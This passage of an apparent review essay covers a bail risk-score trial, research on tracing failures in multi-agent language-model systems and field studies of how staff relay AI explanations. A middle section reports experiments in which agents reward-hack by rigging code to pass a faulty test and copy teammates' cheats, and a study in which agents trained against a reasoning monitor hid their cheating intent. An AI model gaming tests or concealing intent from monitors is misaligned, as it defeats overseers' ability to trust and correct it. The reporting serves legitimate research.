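A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, studied how a simple score affected real decisions. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates the risk that someone under arrest will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. It uses nine facts about age, the current charge and criminal history. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* lists the facts behind each score. The score for new criminal activity uses seven, including age, any pending charge and earlier convictions. The weights are also public, according to Utah Courts' *PSA FAQs*, so anyone with the person's record can work out the scores by hand.

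The PSA is a published formula that produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for missed court dates and one for new crimes, and a warning flag for violent crime. A second published formula, which each county adapts to its own policies, turns these into a recommendation. In Dane County, this formula recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, under which the person signs a promise to return and pays nothing. An official called a commissioner then made the decision.

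In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), staff calculated the scores for every case from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. If the case number was even, the commissioner received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. Otherwise the commissioner decided without it. Commissioners always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Lawyers sometimes told them about the person's job, family and time in the area, or gave more details of the arrest.

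The first analysis covered 1,891 cases. Commissioners ordered signature bonds in 705 of the 943 cases without a printout and in 705 of the 948 cases with one. These rates are almost the same because two opposite changes cancelled out, as the case counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) show.

| Recommendation | Cash bail without the printout | Cash bail with the printout |
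|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

Commissioners who had the printout moved towards the recommendation in both directions. They agreed with it in about 76 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent when they had not seen it.

It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because nobody can observe what a person who received cash bail would have done after a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues solve this by using the random assignment, which should give both groups about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Some of these people receive a signature bond, and the records show that this decision was correct. The others receive cash bail, and the records don't show that it was unnecessary. If the share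 of people correctly given a signature bond is three percentage points lower in one group, the share given unnecessary cash bail must be three points higher.

By this method, the printout did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions. If the commissioners had followed the recommendation every time, they would have been harsher and imposed more unnecessary cash bail.

These analyses used about 40 per cent of the trial's cases. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found modest but statistically significant shifts in decisions towards the recommendation. Among people with a score of 5 for new crimes, for instance, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58 per cent when the commissioner did not. The printout had no significant effect on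 new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or racial fairness. Danser and colleagues think the score probably did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County. They also estimate that requiring bail changed the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of people. If so, even a perfect score could have done little to reduce crime by improving bail decisions.

The trial compared decisions made with and without the score, so it does not show whether commissioners would have reacted differently to a secret formula. It could also have underestimated the score's influence, because the same commissioners handled cases with and without the printout and may have used the simple points system often enough to start applying it from memory. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw a similar effect in a pilot study, where people who had seen the clear two-input model gave estimates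 closer to its predictions even before seeing those predictions. Imai and colleagues looked for signs that earlier cases had influenced later ones in Dane County, and the evidence was consistent with no such influence.

### What the points do not explain

The published points fully explain the scores but leave much of the decision unexplained. In 232 of the 948 cases with a printout, the commissioner went against the recommendation for reasons that cannot be in the formulas. Those reasons may include something in the police account, something a lawyer said, or the commissioner's own view of what counts as a serious risk.

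Commissioners who agreed with the recommendation may not have done so because of the score. Those who had not seen the recommendation made the choice it favoured in 70 per cent of cases, so many of those who agreed would probably have decided the same way without it. Researchers can use the trial to estimate how much the printout changed decisions on average, but not to identify the people whose bail it changed.

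Sometimes a commissioner says what role the score played. Associated Press (2019) reported on a hearing for a man who had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. Commissioner Brian Asmus called it "a close call", ordered a signature bond and said the decision would go along with the assessment. Anyone can check how the formulas produced the recommendation, but they would have to ask Asmus why he found the case close and why he followed the assessment.

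Judges can differ greatly in how often they follow a recommendation. In a separate study of pretrial decisions, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), 15 per cent of judges followed recommendations to release people less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. Judges who departed from the recommendation often gave more weight to criminal history or the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, previous occupation and area also helped to predict how often they followed it, but everything the researchers had observed about the judges still left half of the variation unexplained.

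Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews research on such tools and concludes that they have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Dyevre also finds large gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond to the tools' advice. More detail about the formulas would not fill those gaps, since the formulas are often the best-understood part of the system.

A court could learn more by asking commissioners to record a provisional decision before they see the printout, as in the third apartment experiment. The record would show which decisions changed afterward. If commissioners also wrote down their reasons, a defendant could contest those as well as the points. These records would be imperfect evidence, because commissioners might write what they thought a reviewer wanted to read. Professionals also sometimes withhold explanations from the people affected,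 so the court would still have to decide whether defendants could see the records.

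## Experiments on systems of language-model agents

Researchers can investigate how a message affects a team of language-model agents by saving the team's state partway through a task, changing the message and letting the team continue. Nobody can rerun a bail hearing this way to find out what the commissioner would have decided without the printout. The agents also communicate in words that people can read. These teams should therefore be among the systems where understanding the parts is most likely to explain the whole.

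### How a team of agents works

Several of the experiments used Magentic-One, a system of five agents. One agent, the orchestrator, writes a plan and sends instructions to the others, including one that operates a web browser and one that opens files. They report back in text, and the orchestrator writes a new plan if the first one fails. Other systems add a shared memory. Zhu and colleagues describe a system in which a planner divides up the task and stores intermediate results where every agent can find them, and another agent uses outside tools, such as a service that supplies data.

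Messages like these can contain reasons as well as results, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case for language agents depends on people being able to read them.

People still find the messages hard to use. For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners at a multinational company, who all described a steep learning curve with existing logs and tools. One said that agents carry on when something has clearly gone wrong. Another sometimes waited ten minutes to see whether a fix had worked. The researchers then built a tool that turns the logs into a flowchart. Eight people rated it above the raw logs and a commercial dashboard, but the test did not measure whether they found faults more accurately.

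### Finding the agent and the step at fault

Failure attribution means finding which component, at which step, caused a system's failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test of whether language models can do this. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems that tried to answer questions, many of which required searching the web. An algorithm designed 126 of the systems, and the other was Magentic-One.

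Zhang and colleagues looked for the decisive error in each failure, the earliest step at which a correct action would have led to success. Three experts divided the failures among themselves and labelled each with the agent responsible, the step and a reason. They were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels, so they discussed those until all three agreed, then checked one another's work. The work took 84 hours, about 27 minutes per failure. The experts read the logs but did not rerun the systems, so nobody confirmed that correcting the chosen step would have led to success.

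GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time when it read a whole log at once. Its best accuracy at naming the step was 14.2 per cent, when it read one step at a time. Random guesses would have scored about 21 per cent for agents and 12 per cent for steps. In Magentic-One's longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at naming the step fell almost to zero.

The same methods were more useful when their results were combined across many failures. For the Magentic-One failures as a whole, each method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A developer could use this to choose which agent to improve, but a customer couldn't learn from it why a particular request failed.

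The models in that test are now old, and the logs recorded what each agent wrote but not what it had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judge that the missing inputs make reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures. They collected 220 new failures with full records and had a language model investigate them with access to the correct answer to each task.

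| What the investigator could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the agents wrote | 54% | 17% |
| Full records, including what each agent received | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full records and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The extra information helped most with finding the step. In terms of the loan example, an investigator who sees both sides of the interface finds the step more often than one who sees only the outgoing messages, but still misses it about two times in three.

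Some of the misses may reflect disagreement about what counts as the cause. Suppose a research agent invents a fact and a checking agent misses the error. Correcting either agent would have saved the task. The research agent is at fault under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because its error came first. Chen, Wang and colleagues blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. Both accounts are consistent with the log. A developer deciding what to repair might want to know about both agents, but a benchmark with one correct answer per failure counts one of these two answers as wrong.

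Tracing can look much easier when the failures are artificial. *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) converts a log into a graph whose arrows connect each action to those that depended on it. Two actions are linked if the same agent took both, if one agent sent the other a message, or if one action used data that the other produced. The method works backwards from the visible error and ranks the earlier actions as possible causes. In one example, an analyst agent misreads research about improving a technique as research about replacing it, and two steps later a writer agent declares the technique obsolete. The method picks the misreading as the cause, while GPT-4 picks the next step, where another agent repeats the mistake.

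AgentTrace found the cause in 94.9 per cent of 550 failures, compared with 68.5 per cent for GPT-4. But Wang planted only one fault in each, and put 60 per cent of the faults in the second or third step. A version of AgentTrace that used only the position of each action was right 87.3 per cent of the time. Wang argues that early mistakes tend to be the most damaging in real systems. This is plausible, but a method that relies on it will do badly on failures that start late or have several causes.

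A similar problem affects tests on failures that nobody planted. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) show in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that always naming the last step as the failed one is right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on the data they tested. This is partly because many agents fail by giving up, and by convention the label goes on the step where they stopped.

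Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs by a single agent, looking for the first change to the customer database that made the correct result impossible. They found one in only 66 runs. In the other 530, the agent never made success impossible, so there may be no single step that caused the failure.

### Changing a step and running the system again

Researchers can see from a transcript that an agent misread a web page and that the task later failed, but not whether the task would have succeeded if the agent had read the page correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) therefore argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a claim about why an agent failed needs an experiment, in which researchers return the system to an earlier state, change only the suspected cause and let it continue.

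In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied failed attempts by Magentic-One, a system of language-model agents. A language model picked out a step it suspected was faulty, rewrote the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point, and restarted the agents from there three times. These changes turned about 18 per cent of the failed attempts at harder questions into successes, and 28 per cent at easier ones. In a different system that solves maths problems, they did so for 49 per cent of failed attempts.

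The reruns also exposed wrong explanations. One explanation was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. In the rerun, the agent followed an instruction from Ma and colleagues' method to open the file, but the task still failed. The agent had already opened that file in the original run.

Of 99 diagnoses on one set of questions, the reruns confirmed 16, partly confirmed five and refuted 21. The other 57 remained undecided, often because an agent couldn't carry out the new instruction. One instruction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the browsing agent could only scroll a page at a time. The researchers found this shortcoming, and another in the agent's handling of PDF files, by studying the records of undecided cases. After they gave the agent a way to jump to the bottom and improved its PDF handling, the method solved three of the previously undecided cases.

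Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When labels and found 14 uncertain. In nine of these, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistakes, so several repairs might have worked. GPT-5's answers matched 53 per cent of the clear labels but only 7 per cent of the uncertain ones. Some of the low scores in the original benchmark may therefore be due as much to the labels as to the models.

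A rerun needs a comparison too, since an agent may succeed at the second attempt by luck. *ReplayRCA*, by Canale and Soulis (2026), tests diagnoses of failures by an agent doing back-office work for an online shop. The diagnosing model may replace one of the agent's actions, and the agent then continues on its own five times. The researchers also run five continuations with the original action and subtract their success rate from that of the changed runs. The highest-scoring of 13 recent models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, although the differences between the models were too uncertain to rank them. Every model failed to repair the same five of the 62 failures.

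Models that explained failures well afterwards were not always good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but the weakest of five models at watching a run and stepping in before an irreversible action. A supervisor watching live has to judge each action without knowing what will follow or whether the run will fail.

Researchers also have to check that the restarted system is the same as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated system, whose tools failed at random, at 24 points and continued from copies of each saved state. The copies behaved differently from the original run in nine of the 24 cases when the failure rate was 5 per cent, and in 20 cases when it was 20 per cent. The saved state had left out the program's position in its list of random numbers, and saving that position removed every difference. Copies of the same state always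 agreed with one another, so a researcher who compared only the copies would have missed the problem. The differences never changed the final result, but the test used a fixed procedure in place of a language model, whose later choices might have been more sensitive to them.

Rerunning a system with the suspected mistake corrected gives much better evidence than reading the log, because a wrong diagnosis can fail the test. But a successful repair shows only that the change would have helped. Canale and Soulis note that the step they repair may not be the earliest cause, since a good enough action late in a run can make up for another agent's earlier mistake.

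### An agent alone and an agent in a team

Testing each agent separately helps a developer understand a team of agents only if each agent behaves the same way in the team, which is one of the assumptions on Leveson's list. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this assumption in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and recorded the methods and predictions before each experiment.

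The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They had instructions not to write code to get round the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could submit correct code that failed, report the faulty test, or cheat by making the code return the answer the faulty test expected. Agents in teams could open a record that labelled each of their teammates' earlier submissions as accepted or rejected.

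Fourteen of the experiments used the same model, gpt-5.6-luna. The results below come from several of them, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
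| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

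The model's weights were the same throughout, yet anyone who tested it alone would have concluded that it rarely cheats and badly underestimated how often it cheats in a team. Vaid found that the teams' instructions included a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, with no teammates' work to look at, 30 of 68 cheated. Only four of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and no such sentence. Much of the difference between single agents and team agents therefore came from the text they received, and a tester could have discovered this by giving a single agent the same text.

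How a model responds to a claim can also depend on who seems to have written it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a 2026 experiment that took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and attributed them, unchanged, to a user, a tool or a memory. Models then openly corrected the claims more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. A person reading the log might not expect the label beside a sentence to matter so much.

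These results cover programming problems with one faulty test, and the models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In a real incident in July 2026 involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents, the agents that found a shared message board may already have been looking for ways to cheat, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

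### Whether the written reasoning is true

An agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, can leave out things that influenced the agent, even though it looks like the most direct explanation available. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. They can test this by changing something in the prompt and checking whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions what they changed. Turpin and colleagues did this with hints in 2023. Vaid cites their experiments and a 2025 study in which Chen, Benton and colleagues found that newer models trained to reason at length also leave out things that influenced them.

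Training can lead an agent to conceal its intentions in its written reasoning, rather than merely omit them. In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, which Vaid summarises, a second model could detect cheating by reading an agent's reasoning. The researchers then used this monitor in training to reduce the agent's reward when its reasoning revealed a cheat. Under strong pressure, the agent kept cheating but hid its intention in its reasoning. In 2026, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that concealment can also develop when training penalises only the final actions, and that it carries over to tasks the model has not seen. A company that tries to make its agents' reasoning look better may therefore make it less useful as an explanation.

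In Vaid's experiments, agents that copied an accepted cheat often wrote that the team's record suggested the approach was acceptable. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when it was labelled accepted in the record than when it was labelled rejected or had no label, so the stated reason was at least partly true of the agents as a group.

The explanation was also incomplete. Many agents copied cheats that were labelled rejected in the record, which suggests that seeing working code was itself a cause of copying. Correct solutions always failed the faulty test, and the cheat showed a way to pass. An agent that wrote about acceptance might have copied the code without any label, and its transcript cannot show whether it would have. Vaid therefore treats the label experiments as better evidence than the agents' own accounts.

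The monitoring results are a reason to keep examining written reasoning. Even when it leaves out some of what influenced the model, it can reveal a plan to cheat, and an investigator can use it to choose which step to change in a rerun.

### A pipeline that people can trace

Designers can avoid relying on free-form reasoning by making a system produce its answer in set stages and save the result of each. Pehlke and Jansen (2025), in *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, built such a system to carry out an established method for analysing complicated systems. Agents playing different stakeholders propose relevant factors. Another agent rates the strength, from 0 to 3, and direction of each factor's influence on each of the others. An ordinary program then adds up the scores and sorts the factors into four roles. For example, a factor is "active", and so a likely place to intervene,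 if it influences others more than average but receives no more influence than average.

Pehlke and Jansen ran the pipeline 100 times on the problem of transporting clothes from Shanghai to Scandinavian shops, and compared the results with a study people had done with the same method. On average, a run matched 55.5 per cent of the 26 factors in that study. The figure ranged from 23.1 to 80.8 per cent, even though every run started from the same prompt. The matched factors had the same role as in the earlier study 56.6 per cent of the time.

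A reader can trace everything the program did. If fuel prices came out as active, the table of scores shows which numbers led to that result, and anyone can repeat the addition. But the table doesn't show why the language model gave a particular influence a 3 instead of a 2, and small changes in the scores can move a factor into a different role. Pehlke and Jansen say they do not aim to make the model's internal computations transparent.

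The comparison with people is hard to interpret as a test of the explanation. Another group of experts might also have chosen different factors, as Pehlke and Jansen point out, so 55.5 per cent agreement does not mean that the model's other choices were mistakes. Even perfect agreement would not have shown why the model chose its factors. A language model that graded the analyses gave the runs an average of 92.97 out of 100 and the human study 93, but it graded them on completeness and organisation, so an analysis could do well even if nobody could justify the scores it relied on.

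### Explaining a failed run from its parts

Zhu and colleagues argue that explanations of the components cannot explain why a whole run failed. They offer reasons but no experiment, so their reasons are worth comparing with the evidence from agent teams.

A system built from interpretable components can still be hard to explain, partly because the explanations of its components come in forms that are hard to combine. An investigator might have a map of the pixels that mattered to an image model, a list of the words that mattered to a language model and a log of the tools the system used. The agent experiments mostly avoid this problem because nearly everything in them is text. Investigators still struggled to identify the faulty step, so having all the explanations in text isn't enough to make faults easy to find.

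Zhu and colleagues also point out that a mistake may do its damage several steps later, after other agents have built on it. The fall in accuracy on long logs supports this. Wang's graphs and Ma and colleagues' reruns did trace some mistakes through to their effects, but both methods needed more than an account of each agent. Wang had to know what each agent passed to which other agents, and Ma and colleagues had to be able to restart the team. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a review of more than 1,600 agent logs, which found that poor coordination and bad system design did as much harm as the errors of individual models. Explaining each agent separately would tend to miss those faults.

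The claim is therefore convincing for explanations of components alone, but it is too strong if it means that nobody can explain a run by studying the system's parts and their connections. For example, Vaid explained much of a team's cheating by changing a sentence or a label in the text its members received.

Dividing credit or blame among agents is harder. Zhu and colleagues reject Shapley values for this purpose because computing them would require running the system with every possible combination of components missing. A team without its planner may do nothing, so removing the planner is a poor way to measure how well it did its job. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead keeps every component in place, has the agent choose again at a particular step, and measures how the range of outcomes shifts. It can then estimate Shapley values for steps that affect one another. So far it has passed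 tests only on artificial cases with known answers.

Zhu and colleagues' last reason is that when a system handles many requests at once, an investigator may not know which messages belong to the request that failed. The main benchmarks can't test this, because only one agent acts at a time in Who&When and in Chen, Wang and colleagues' collection, and Ma and colleagues left out logs of agents working simultaneously. For example, a bank's agents might process hundreds of loan applications at once and share a memory. If an agent refused a loan after reading a note about the wrong applicant, every message in the log could be clear, but an investigator couldn't make sense of the refusal until they worked out whose note it was.

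## Field studies of explanation at work

A loan officer who gets an explanation from an AI system can read it aloud to the applicant, reword it, or leave it on the screen and say something else. The bank's records may never show which, so researchers have to spend time in the office to find out. By contrast, when one AI agent in a team sends another a message, the log keeps a copy.

*Let Me Explain* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) compares three workplaces where managers had assigned a decision to a machine-learning tool. The experts who used to make the decision could not easily overrule the tool, but they still had to explain its decisions to their clients, who could be customers or colleagues.

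| | Bank | Plant breeding | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | German bank, about 135,000 employees | Developer of new plant varieties, about 3,000 employees | Consumer goods firm, over 200,000 employees |
| Experts | Loan consultants | Seed sorters | Recruiters |
| Clients | Loan customers | Supply chain managers | Senior managers |
| What the tool decides | Who gets a loan, and on what terms | Which seeds are good enough | Who gets a job interview |
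| What it supplies as reasons | A page of bullet points | Graphs and a ranking of features | Personality scores and graphs |
| Fieldwork | 2019–2025 | 2021–2023 | 2018–2022 |
| Days of observation | About 31 | About 170 | About 180 |
| Interviews and conversations | 70 | 23 | 46 or 56 |

For recruitment, Mayer and colleagues report 46 interviews and conversations in their description of the fieldwork, but they list 35 recruiters and 21 senior managers, 56 in total, in their summary of the data.

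The three cases show what can happen to an explanation after a computer produces it. They aren't evidence of how staff would treat an interpretable model, because staff found all three models opaque, and the reasons, graphs and scores only approximated how the tools reached their decisions.

### The page the customer did not see

Until 2017 the bank's consultants had a good deal of freedom. Fixed rules excluded unemployed and over-indebted customers, but a consultant could approve a borderline case at a higher interest rate. Consultants explained refusals by pointing to things customers could recognise, such as the size of their debts, and sometimes drew charts or worked through the sums with them.

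Then management handed the decision to the tool. A consultant now enters the customer's data, clicks "make a decision" and reads the result. After a refusal, the tool also produces a page of bullet points meant to help the consultant understand and explain the decision.

Consultants often found the page unconvincing. One consultant could not see how the tool could refuse someone with an above-average income and no debts. The page gave the reason as "unstable financial situation", and the consultant had no idea what that meant.

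Many consultants hid the page from customers, for instance by not turning the screen towards them, and offered reasons of their own. If the page listed low income as the reason for a refusal but the consultant thought the income was high, the consultant might mention a new income threshold or a bad credit history, because these had been common causes of refusal in the past. One consultant found it "quite convenient" to say that inflation or the currency market had led to new thresholds, since the customer had no way of knowing. Mayer and colleagues call it masking when an expert hides the tool's output and explains the decision in terms of their own expertise.

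Consultants were motivated by fear of losing their jobs as well as by confusion. A consultant who admitted to merely typing in data would be telling the customer that they might as well apply online. An interpretable model would have reduced the confusion but not the fear, so even a consultant who understood every branch of the bank's decision tree would have had a reason to hide its role.

In one meeting that Mayer and colleagues observed, a consultant looked at the screen and told a customer that the application had failed because of a problem in his credit history. The customer replied that he had no outstanding debts. The consultant insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about, and the customer gave up, still puzzled. The researchers do not say whether this reason came from the tool or from the consultant, and the customer had no way to tell. If the consultant had made it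 up, the customer might have spent weeks looking for an entry that did not exist.

Customers seldom argued, because they assumed the consultant knew best. Some decided to try another bank. Most people apply for a loan only once or a few times over several years, so consultants heard little criticism and went on masking. During the researchers' last visit in 2025, managers worried that customers would stop seeing the point of a bank with branches and personal advisers.

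Explanations reached refused customers at this bank in two steps. The page approximated the model's reasons, and the consultant might then give the customer an invented reason instead. Researchers who test explanations by removing inputs and watching the output would check only the first step. Where the law requires lenders to give the reasons they actually applied, an accurate page on the consultant's screen would not be enough. The study shows that consultants invented reasons and why they did so, but not in what share of refusals.

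### Seed sorters who learned to read the machine

Similarly, the seed sorters used to judge seeds by eye and by hand, and choose which of 150 parameters, such as colour and shape, to sort them by. They also told supply chain managers what was wrong with a batch, which helped the managers decide which buyer should get it. The new machines examine each seed with X-rays and other imaging and sort it immediately, so nobody has a chance to overrule them.

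At first the sorters also masked. When a machine rated a batch as poor, a sorter would find a visible defect in the seeds and name it as the cause, "even if that was not the reason from the model", as one sorter said.

This did not satisfy the managers for long. One phoned to ask why a machine had rejected so many seeds, and the sorter glanced at the graph and guessed discoloration. Later that week, the manager complained in a team meeting that "color" was not enough information to plan where to send a batch.

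As they worked beside the machines every day, the sorters started to notice patterns in the images that they hadn't used in their old methods. They discussed these patterns with one another, and in time they could show a manager which part of an image might mean some seeds would come up late. These conversations turned into weekly meetings, where the sorters also asked where a batch was going and what mattered to that buyer. The managers' interest encouraged the sorters to set up small research projects comparing image features with how the seeds grew in the field. Mayer and colleagues call this "enhancing" because the experts add their own new knowledge to the tool's output.

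The new explanations were much more useful, but they did not necessarily show why the machine rejected a batch. A sorter who finds that uneven chlorophyll goes with uneven germination has learned something about seeds, but the machine may have rejected the batch for another reason. The difference matters because managers relied on the sorters' accounts to answer buyers' complaints, and sometimes refused a refund on the grounds that the buyer had not looked after the seed. A buyer who was refused a refund would want evidence that the account was true as well as convincing, which the study did not test.

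### Recruiters who preferred the score

Recruiters had the opposite problem from the consultants, because their clients had never much respected their judgement. Senior managers thought people who worked in a department knew better than the recruiters did who would do well there. After one interview, a manager asked why the recruiters had let such a terrible candidate through the first round.

The recruiters therefore welcomed a tool that predicted candidates' suitability from their personality traits, even though they no longer made the decision or had access to CVs and motivation letters. They put the tool's scores and graphs on their slides and left out their own opinions, which Mayer and colleagues call showcasing. They did not understand the outputs well themselves. One had "no clue" why certain traits appeared in a candidate's word cloud, or whether they were the strongest or the weakest.

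The data impressed managers at first, but then they started to ask what it meant. When one manager was told that a candidate had a personality score of 59, the manager asked whether that was good or bad. After learning that it was low, the manager asked why.

At the end of 2019, the recruiters began a four-month project with the tool's developers to produce a better report. The new report compared each candidate with high- and low-performing employees, highlighted the candidate's unusually strong and weak traits, and suggested interview questions about them. This is the fourth practice, calibrating, in which experts adjust the output until clients can use it without further explanation. The report looked neutral, but recruiters had chosen the comparison groups and written the descriptions of the scores.

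Managers liked the report and used it in interviews. One doubted a candidate's motivation but argued for hiring her, partly because her score was the highest. The clearer report seems to have given the score more influence, much as the printout in Dane County moved commissioners towards its recommendation, but the study does not show that the score deserved it. Managers could now see how a candidate compared with successful employees, but not why the tool had chosen that candidate over someone it had filtered out.

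### Why some explanations improved

Mayer and colleagues trace the differences to two conditions. The first is whether clients regard the experts' knowledge as unique. If they do, experts hide the tool to protect that standing; otherwise, they can draw on the tool's authority. The second is whether experts see their clients often enough to learn what the clients need. When they do, complaints push them to improve vague explanations.

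| | Experts meet the same clients regularly | Experts usually meet a client once |
|---|---|---|
| Clients regard the expertise as unique | Seed sorters: masking, then enhancing | Loan consultants: masking throughout |
| Clients question the expertise | Recruiters: showcasing, then calibrating | No case |

The empty cell shows that the comparison can support only limited conclusions. The evidence that regular contact matters comes mostly from comparing the seed company with the bank, which differ in many other ways. The seed sorters' clients were colleagues who could complain in a meeting, while the bank's customers could leave. The sorters could also watch their machines at work all day, while the consultants had one page to go on. Any of these differences might explain why the consultants did not change. The researchers noticed what the cases had in common while each was working on a separate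 study, so the cases suggested the theory and can't also test it.

The evidence about how explanations changed within each workplace is stronger. At the seed company, a researcher spent about 170 days with the sorters over two years, and could connect what the sorters said before and after the managers' complaints with the complaints themselves. If a survey had asked the sorters whether they explained the machine's decisions, they would probably have answered "yes" in both periods. The bank study had far fewer days of observation, but these were part of six years of fieldwork that included many interviews.

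None of this shows what the same consultants would have done with an interpretable model or with regular customers. The bank could partly answer this by having randomly chosen branches give the page to every refused customer, then comparing what those customers did next with what refused customers did at other branches.

Mayer and colleagues study the authority of experts, so they also judge the practices mainly by whether clients understood and accepted the decisions. People can accept a false explanation, so a consultant who invented a convincing one might have done well by this standard.

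### Putting limits around an opaque model

The Danish Business Authority, a government agency with about 700 employees, registers companies, checks their annual statements and looks for fraud. It used several models that nobody could explain in full, but it restricted what they could do and left the decisions to its staff. Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021), in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, studied eight of the agency's projects through interviews with 14 people, internal documents and the field diaries of one of the researchers, who worked there.

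Asatiani and colleagues call the arrangement envelopment, a term from robotics. A factory marks off the floor within reach of a robot arm and keeps people out, so the robot never has to recognise a person. Robbins had proposed in 2020 that organisations could contain opaque AI models in a similar way, with five kinds of limit. Asatiani and colleagues found four of the five in use.

| Limit on | What the agency did |
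|---|---|
| The situations a model meets | A filter removed images that were not documents before the signature model could process them |
| Training data | Staff retrained models from time to time, and no model learned from new cases by itself |
| Inputs | Staff found a way to rotate photographs of identity documents so that the software read them more reliably |
| Outputs | Models gave probabilities, and a case worker checked the result |
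| Purposes | The researchers heard no discussion of this, probably because regulations already fixed the purposes |

The agency added the filter because of a test of the signature model, a neural network that estimates whether someone has signed the document that sets up a company. An outside evaluator gave the network a picture of a wooden toy animal, and it classified the picture as a signed document. The agency used the filter to make sure that the network would receive only documents, and did not try to work out how the network had reached its answer.

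If the model flags a document as missing a signature, a case worker checks the document and rejects it if there is none. When the company calls to ask why, the case worker can say that they looked and found no signature. One of the agency's data scientists pointed out that they don't have to say that "the neural network said it because of a variable 644 in the corner".

Danish case workers and German loan consultants both gave their own reasons instead of the model's. The case workers had checked the documents and could have accepted them, so the reasons they gave were true. The consultants could not change the decision, so their opinions about thresholds or credit histories played no part in it. A person can explain a decision without understanding the model behind it if they made the decision and give their actual reasons for it.

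This works best when anyone can check the answer by looking. Another of the agency's models estimates the probability that a newly registered company is committing fraud. It combines many decision trees, which are readable individually but not together. A case worker who investigates a company and finds false accounts can explain that finding. But if the company turns out to be honest and its director asks why the agency investigated it, the case worker may know only that the model gave it a high probability of fraud. Envelopment can make the final decision explainable without explaining how the agency came to look at the case.

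It also relies on the case workers continuing to check. Someone who has confirmed hundreds of missing signatures in a row may start to glance at the documents instead of examining them, and then the model's output in effect becomes the decision. Asatiani and colleagues give no figures for how often case workers disagreed with a model. They report that case workers could raise or lower a model's threshold or switch it off, and that case workers once switched off a model because its output was useless to them, after which the developers took it back for retraining.

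The agency also built many small models, each for a narrow task, and linked them loosely so that an error in one would be less likely to spread to the others. This design is close to what Simon called near decomposability, and it makes the faulty part easier to find.

Retraining also served as a form of explanation. One case worker, who did not consider himself technical, said that training a model and seeing what came out had made him understand it a lot better. An adviser from an outside organisation that used one of the agency's models was less happy with being told how it worked, which he compared to a lecture on brain surgery for five-year-olds. These are only two remarks, but they suggest that staff may learn more from trying cases on a model than from a description of it.

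Asatiani and colleagues, like Rudin, advise organisations to make a serious effort to find an interpretable model before turning to envelopment. They studied a single public agency and did not interview the companies whose documents it rejected. Their evidence shows that staff were satisfied with the explanations they could give, but not whether the companies were.

### People who interpret the output for others

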